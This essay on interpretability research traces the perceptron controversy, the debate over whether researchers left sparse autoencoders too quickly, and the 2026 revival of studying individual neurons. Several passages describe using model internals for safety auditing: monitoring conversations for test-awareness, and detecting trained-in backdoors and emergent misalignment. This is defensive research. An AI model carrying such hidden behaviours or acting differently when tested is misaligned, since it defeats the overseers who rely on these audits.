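The perceptron was an early neural network, developed by Frank Rosenblatt in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved limits on what such networks could compute. The best-known limit is easy to derive for the simplest perceptron, which adds up its weighted inputs and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold *t*. Suppose it has two inputs and should answer "yes" only when exactly one of them is on. Each weight must then be greater than *t*, but their sum must not be. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so *t* can't be negative. But two numbers greater than a non-negative *t* always add up to more than *t*, so no weights will work.

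The proof doesn't apply to a network with an extra layer of units between its inputs and its output, which can solve this problem. Minsky and Papert nevertheless suspected that extending perceptrons would be "sterile". Interest in neural networks had faded by the end of the 1960s and returned only in the 1980s, when back-propagation became a popular way to train networks with several layers.

In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran questioned the standard account, in which the proofs showed that neural networks had no future. Researchers in the area read the results in different ways. Olazaran argued that the damning interpretation became official because symbolic AI, a rival approach based on manipulating symbols according to rules, was establishing itself with its own funding channels and authorities. In his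 earlier thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), he wrote that once a dispute like this closes, the losing side can accept the winners' view or carry on in isolation, and that its arguments become harder to make plausible as new work builds on the winners' view.

Olazaran goes further and argues that the winning side's technical superiority resulted from the end of the dispute, so it can't explain why the dispute ended. That seems too strong here, because researchers in 1969 lacked a well-known, practical way to train networks with several layers, which was a serious obstacle whoever controlled the funding. But when a field moves its money and students elsewhere, fewer people are left trying to remove the obstacle. If Olazaran is right about the funding, hiding the proofs from half the field would have made little difference, and protecting a few jobs for neural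 network researchers would have helped more.

The perceptron case is a closer parallel to the worry about SAEs than Palmer's case, because Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct and Palmer's conclusion was false. With SAEs, most people accept the measurements but disagree about how broadly they apply.

### The charge that people left SAEs too fast

Garriga-Alonso called the reaction against SAEs an overcorrection. His evidence that this had happened was that people told him SAEs didn't work and implied that he should study something else. He traced much of the earlier enthusiasm to Neel Nanda's charisma and to the many young researchers Nanda was mentoring. Nanda also co-wrote the DeepMind post that Garriga-Alonso thought had turned opinion. If Garriga-Alonso is right, many people adopted the method and later doubted it under the same influence, so their agreement shouldn't count as that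 many independent judgements.

Most of Garriga-Alonso's post argues that SAEs deserve more work. He admitted that they hadn't helped his own research, which used small recurrent networks that he could analyse by hand, and that they typically explained only about 80% of the variance in a model's activations. But many latents make sense to people, and simple properties, such as whether a word starts with A, often have a latent that predicts them well. Researchers can also use SAEs to trace how a model reaches an answer by adding an "error node" that contains whatever the SAE failed to reproduce. If the error node matters for the answer, they know that the latents have missed something important. According to Garriga-Alonso, Anthropic used this technique in a large study of one of its models.

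He also suggested ways to improve SAEs. An SAE might use earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active, or choose latents by reinforcement learning. Researchers might keep adding latents and discard those that don't work. Or the theory behind SAEs might be wrong about how models represent concepts, and a better theory might make SAEs "just start working".

These are good reasons for somebody to continue, but they are weaker evidence of an overcorrection, because he didn't estimate how many people had left or how many should have stayed, and he hadn't tested the improvements. He also called finding a model's concepts the only way to make progress on fully understanding how it thinks, yet described a group taking a different approach based on the model's weights.

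Smith and colleagues had speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in SAEs. If they were right, a large fall in SAE research was desirable, but someone who thought the original level was about right could see the same fall as an overcorrection. Their post was also milder than the opinion it apparently helped to create, that SAEs don't work. They presented informal results that they didn't think suited a paper, and wrote that future SAE work was valuable if it concentrated on understanding and fixing the method's limitations.

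Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped create the AxBench steering benchmark, thinks the field overreacted in both directions. In August 2024 he warned that researchers were converging on SAEs too early, without a record of successes to justify it. He later said that for about ten months, until March 2025, many people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing. In his view, negative evaluations had little influence until respected insiders began to agree with them, and then opinion changed irrationally fast. He compared this to hearing that a jigsaw is good only for curved cuts and deciding that carpentry is useless. He thought it would have been rational for the field to spread its effort over several methods, which Kitcher's argument also supports.

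Potts remarked in 2026 that interpretability researchers do more hand-wringing about methods and minor setbacks than people in any other area of AI. He contrasted them with researchers in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, who carried on after learning that some apparent breakthroughs came from contaminated data. This comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because a field that carries on can also stay with a bad method too long. But Potts works on rival interpretability methods, so he had little reason to defend SAEs, which gives his complaint about the retreat from them more weight.

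An outside result did matter, which qualifies his account of insiders and outsiders. The DeepMind team changed course partly because of AxBench, which outsiders had written, though the other two negative results the team cited came from papers that shared authors with its own post. But AxBench apparently changed most people's minds only after a prominent team had endorsed it.

### What happened after March 2025

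The worst outcome in Zollman's model requires everyone to stop testing the method, and this did not happen to SAEs. The repairs to AxBench came from three groups after the DeepMind post. In 2026, researchers published at least ten papers that tested SAEs, tried to improve them or supplied benchmarks for them. DeepMind itself released a new public collection of SAEs in December 2025. Much of this work was critical, but critical tests also produce the evidence that could rehabilitate a method.

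AI companies also continued to use SAEs. In June 2026, Anthropic described how its researchers look for important latents that were active in a conversation where a model behaved worryingly, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use those latents to monitor other conversations. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, a document about the model's safety and abilities, they identified relevant groups of latents by comparing contrasting prompts.

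The work was still awkward, because even a short conversation can produce thousands of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme therefore averaged the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9, when the answer is 88. The most active latents in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active one in the new SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

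A language model that compared the two kinds of SAE preferred the new one's description of a turn 77% of the time. It picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the new latents and 95% of the time with the ordinary ones, whose descriptions often contain specific words from the text. Anthropic asked readers to treat these results like preliminary findings at a lab meeting. The work shows that people at a leading company still thought SAEs worth using and improving, but because it only compared SAEs with each other, it doesn't show that they beat simpler methods at the same job.

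This evidence rules out a literal exodus from SAE research. It is consistent with an adjustment, in which fewer people work on SAEs and those who remain concentrate on uses and known faults, but it doesn't prove that one happened. Ten papers in a year could be a steep fall or a rise, depending on the 2024 count. Papers also appear months after the work begins, and a company can keep using a tool that hardly anyone is developing. A better measure would be the share of interpretability researchers, especially new ones, who worked mainly on SAEs before and after March 2025. Even a sharp fall in that share would be an overcorrection only if it went below the level the evidence supported.

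Valuable experiments that nobody does would be a more direct sign that too few people are working on a method. For example, nobody seems to have yet rerun a comparison that SAEs lost, using less sparse SAEs and the original baseline. This would take much less work than inventing a new architecture, and a positive result would change many people's view of SAEs. But the experiment may be missing more because of what the remaining SAE researchers prefer to work on than because there are too few of them.

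## Neurons, a method dropped and taken up again

SAEs became popular because researchers had given up on a simpler method, trying to understand models one neuron at a time. Most interpretability researchers dropped it in the early 2020s, and in late 2026 several groups argued that this had been a mistake. The field has had longer to learn from this decision than from DeepMind's decision about SAEs, but the new evidence still doesn't settle whether dropping the method was right.

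### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Researchers were optimistic at first. *Curve detectors*, an article from that period, reports curve-detecting neurons in every vision model the team had explored in detail. The team believed that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits, people might be able to reverse-engineer whole networks. Much of the early work used InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014.

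Two discoveries in that model undermined the plan. One was the neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The other was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. They and their colleagues used this circuit to introduce the idea of superposition. If this idea was right, researchers could learn almost nothing from knowing which concepts shared a neuron, and many of them turned to SAEs instead.

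But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. A neuron might respond to several things because they have something in common, or because training went badly. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites better evidence from a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who trained probes that could use only a few neurons in Pythia language models. Many of the neurons were polysemantic, but small combinations of them let the probes recover concepts cleanly. We would expect this from superposition but not from a simple failure of training.

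### What the 2023 studies measured

Low scores in 2023 made neurons look even worse. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that people know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs but not why that arithmetic produces the model's behaviour. Anthropic was therefore looking for units that people could understand, and it studied a small, one-layer language model. A rater scored neurons on a rubric with a maximum of 14, and the median neuron got 0. According to Cammarata, a 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron did.

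In OpenAI's study, a project that Cammarata had started, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2, an older language model. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the researchers measured how accurate the predictions were. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activations for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, which is the 1.7% that Cammarata cites.

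A neuron could fail OpenAI's test because it was unintelligible, but also because GPT-4 missed the pattern or predicted badly from a good explanation. Even a neuron with two perfectly clear jobs could fail. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 2% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Half of the active tokens are about chess and half are about rain. If the explanation mentions only chess, and GPT-4 predicts every chess token correctly, the prediction captures

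0.0098² / (0.0196 × 0.0099) ≈ 49.5%

of the variance. The top of the fraction is the squared covariance between the prediction and the real activation, and the bottom is the product of their variances. The neuron just misses the threshold, although a person could describe it completely in three words.

The 1.7% is therefore closer to a minimum for the share of readable neurons in GPT-2 than to an estimate of it. Anthropic's score has a similar weakness, since it depended on what a rater could infer from one kind of evidence. Neither study could show whether newer models would have the same problem.

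### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026, after joining Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. He called the essay informal and its main claim a working hypothesis. He argued that researchers, including himself, had misread the classic examples and then studied neurons with weak tools.

Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). His objection to the second example is stronger. Superposition requires later neurons to read "car" back out of the dog neurons, but he says nothing in the network reads that combination. He never saw another circuit like it, and as far as he knows, nobody has published one.

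More generally, almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture. He reports that after ordinary improvements to it, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Because the size didn't change, this is good evidence against the idea that the original network mixed concepts because it had too few neurons.

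He also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes arbitrary mixing, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had several. The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it, though he thinks the messiest neurons have expanded to cover related concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

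He calls this kind of growth recursive generalization. In one language model, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

For current language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He divides each neuron into two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles instead of neurons raises the share with one main job, because a neuron that responds to chess when positive and to rain when negative counts as two poles with one job each instead of one neuron with two unrelated jobs.

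The estimate also depends on how weak an activation has to be for the auditor to ignore it. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and the auditor has to decide whether to count these as one function. Automated tools can also overcount a neuron's functions. One tool assigned unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron because it looked only at earlier words and missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata warns that the 90% is only a rough indication.

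The model, the tools, the unit being counted and the standard for calling a job clear all changed between the two studies, so the difference between 1.7% and 90% doesn't measure how much neurons have improved.

### Goodfire's tests

In November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The team considered three reasons neurons could be hopeless to interpret: they might rarely have an identifiable role, respond strongly to too many different things, or have activity that is impossible to predict from a description.

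The first test measured how many neurons matter at once. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on each pass through the model, the language-modelling loss rose by 2.9%. This average increase is small, but it could come from large increases on a few tokens. If the original loss was 2.0, the rise was 0.058. Spread evenly across tokens, that rise would lower the model's probability for the correct next token by about 6%. If it all fell on 2% of the tokens, the probability at those tokens would drop to about an eighteenth of its original value.

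The team then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They describe modes by what the neuron does in the network, so texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode.

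In the last group of tests, AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description of it. A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is easier than finding the neuron's texts in a large collection. If a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't, then out of 10,000 passages the judge will flag 95 correctly and 495 wrongly. The neuron will fire in only about 16% of the flagged passages.

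The simulation test is more demanding. The team switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection, which would be difficult if the descriptions had only picked out coincidences.

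These scores should be compared with a control, because any direction in a model's activations has some texts that activate it most, and an agent may find a pattern in almost any list of texts. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines, although the main figures in their abstract are for neurons alone. A random direction combines many neurons, so neurons should score clearly higher if they are natural units. Partly random SAEs did surprisingly well on some measures, and SAEs trained on random networks got good automated scores, so a high score for neurons is much weaker evidence than a large lead over random directions.

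Before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* the first experimental evidence that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. This means a researcher doesn't need more neurons than SAE latents to account for a behaviour. The team then built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. The sparsity result is easier to interpret than the 90% estimate because it compares neurons directly with SAEs, the method that replaced them.

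### Three objections, revisited

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions using a different approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what makes each neuron fire and also at what it adds to the model's output, by interpreting the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream.

The first objection is that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the word "John". An automated description based on the texts that activated the neuron didn't mention John. Across the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

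This makes the neuron easier to understand, but not necessarily more useful. Someone who used the John neuron to look for password cracking would also get Bible questions. Likewise, if the cat and car neuron detects a V shape, someone who used it to look for cats would also get cars. In both cases, a researcher needs to look at other neurons to know which meaning is present, and the 1% doesn't measure how hard that is.

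Another objection is that a model may represent the same concept differently in different layers. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. If this holds for other models, researchers can compare neurons in different layers without first translating between the layers.

The last objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that this is true, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people may be able to read how a model recalls a fact even when they can't remove it by switching off one neuron.

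### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons help with safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the texts that activated them most, and the words their outputs promoted. Neither method of choosing required labelled examples or new training.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than simple classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs also usually do worse than simple classifiers when labels are available. Neurons may still be useful when there are no labels, but a language model can also judge whether text is harmful without labels, and it is a stronger alternative than keyword search.

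Neurons steered about as well as trained methods, which is better than SAEs first did on AxBench. The result also fits the later finding that a latent's effect on the output is a better guide to steering than what activates it, because Shone and Dunlap considered neurons' outputs from the start.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to find hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into models. These included backdoors, which appear only after a particular trigger, and emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. They compared each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. Neurons suit this comparison because finetuning leaves the list of neurons unchanged, while training a separate SAE on each model may produce different lists of latents. The neurons helped an auditor find the behaviours, though models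 deliberately trained to have a behaviour may be easier to audit than a model that acquired one by accident.

### More neurons in larger models

The most detailed reply to Goodfire was *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a new group's first post on the forum LessWrong. The group took the 2.9% rise in loss from Goodfire's paper as a limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts.

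In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

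In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even if only 3% of neurons were unclear, as Cammarata estimated for a different model, about 8,600 unclear neurons would contribute to each of the largest model's predictions. Explaining everything the model does on a token is therefore much harder than explaining a typical neuron.

This doesn't contradict the claim that individual neurons are readable, and it partly reflects how the group set the limit. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit allows them a smaller increase. A model with a loss of 3 can rise by 0.087, but one with a loss of 2 can rise by only 0.058. The larger model therefore has to stay closer to its original predictions, which probably requires more neurons. Explaining one behaviour may also take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions,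 as Arora and colleagues' work on circuits suggests.

The group criticizes Goodfire's choice of model more directly. Goodfire left untouched one expert that the model uses on every token. If that expert's neurons are included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. Neurons are still fairly sparse by this measure, but less so than by Goodfire's.

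Routing may also make neurons look cleaner than they are. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialize in code. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group used a standard clustering method to sort tokens by similarity instead of by the router's choices. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent cleanness came from sorting the tokens. The group hadn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the problem may not arise there.

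### Stronger critics

More established researchers doubted that the essay justified the excitement. Chris Potts thought it was little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thought Cammarata had used the word "readable" too loosely.

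Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internal workings that people understand at below 0.01%. This can be true even if 90% of neuron poles have one main function. Someone could know what every neuron responds to and still be unable to explain why thousands of them together produced a lie. Cammarata accepts that his findings aren't a full solution and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

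Goodfire's results may also depend on ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody anticipated, so researchers should test neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, nonsense, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also suggests comparing explanations against a good baseline, which is how well someone can predict the model's behaviour from reading the prompt alone.

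Neurons can be readable, but some evidence from vision models still favours the methods that replaced them. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments with people that dictionary-based representations had an advantage over neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions in which a model's activations vary most.

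Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a theory that would partly reconcile the two sides. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where saving space matters more, but not in MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. For example, if 100 other concepts are active and each adds random noise of about 0.02 to a reading, the total noise is about 0.2, compared with a signal of 1. A network might still work with that much noise at one step, but not at every step. If she is right, neurons could be readable while people who study the residual stream still need SAEs or something similar.

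Goodfire also has money at stake. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Anthropic, where Shone and Dunlap did their research, is one of Goodfire's backers. These interests make independent tests more valuable, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

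### Was it a mistake to leave neurons?

Many people concluded more from the early results than those results supported. The results came from an image classifier, a one-layer language model and GPT-2, so they couldn't show that neurons in every later model would be unreadable. The narrower claim, that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently different things, had much broader support. By the time of the 2023 studies, people who looked for such neurons in realistic models kept finding them.

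The evidence favoring SAEs over neurons was weaker than it seemed. Researchers mostly asked whether people or language models could describe a unit, and by this measure SAE latents looked much better than neurons. They had far less evidence about which was more useful for downstream tasks. Direct evidence that neurons are as sparse as SAEs came only after SAEs had done worse than simpler methods in several comparisons.

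Implementation may account for much of what went wrong in the 2023 studies. GPT-4 wrote short explanations without the experiments that agents now run, and the researchers knew that a low score could come from a bad explanation. They didn't have the agents of 2026, but they could have checked whether any later neuron in the car circuit read the combination, using only the network they already had. That check would have weakened the most famous example of superposition, though not the evidence from small groups of neurons in Pythia.

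The best defence of the people who stopped studying neurons is how long the work would have taken. At ten minutes each, studying GPT-2's 307,000 neurons by hand would have taken one person about 51,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. An automated method had just failed on more than 98% of them. Moving most of the effort to a promising new method was reasonable.

Stopping completely would have been harder to justify. Every model has neurons, so nobody has to train a dictionary to keep the method available, and a small team could have repeated the 2023 test whenever the tools improved. Some people did continue. Tigges and colleagues cite work on neurons from 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025, and the revival builds on it. If there was an overcorrection, it was that so many people came to believe neurons were unreadable, which gave newcomers little reason to check.

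### Results that would decide the question

Whether dropping neurons now looks like a mistake depends on which of three explanations is right. The early evidence may have been misread, and neurons in the old models did have clear functions. That evidence may have been right for the models and tools of its time. Or neurons in current models may be much less readable or useful than Goodfire's results suggest.

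The evidence from InceptionV1 supports the first two explanations. If Cammarata is right, he and Olah misread the car circuit, but the original architecture did produce messy deep layers. For language models, nobody seems to have separated the effect of better tools from the effect of newer models. Researchers could separate them by running the current tools on GPT-2 and the 2023 procedure on a current model, with random directions as a control in both.

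| Explanation | Current tools on GPT-2 | 2023 procedure on a current model | Neurons' lead over random directions in a current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The early evidence was misread | Most neurons have clear jobs | Scores stay low | Large |
| Older models were harder to read | Most neurons remain unclear | Scores rise well above 1.7% | Large |
| The revival is overstated | Uncertain | Scores stay low | Small |

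inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim, which could show whether Goodfire's estimate is too high. To show whether the field was wrong in 2023, someone also has to test older models such as GPT-2 with current tools. The raters shouldn't know whether they are looking at a neuron, an SAE latent or a random direction, and the texts should include unusual ones. If researchers using current tools find clear functions for most of GPT-2's neurons, the people who stopped studying neurons were wrong about them, but their decision may still have been reasonable because they didn't have those tools.

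Even if neurons do much better than random directions, they may not be worth using. To find out, researchers need to run the same audits with neurons, SAEs, and a language model that reads only the text, allowing equal time for each. If neurons reveal hidden behaviours that the other two miss, the field probably abandoned them too completely. If they only match the language model, the revival will have improved people's understanding of neurons without giving auditors much reason to use them.
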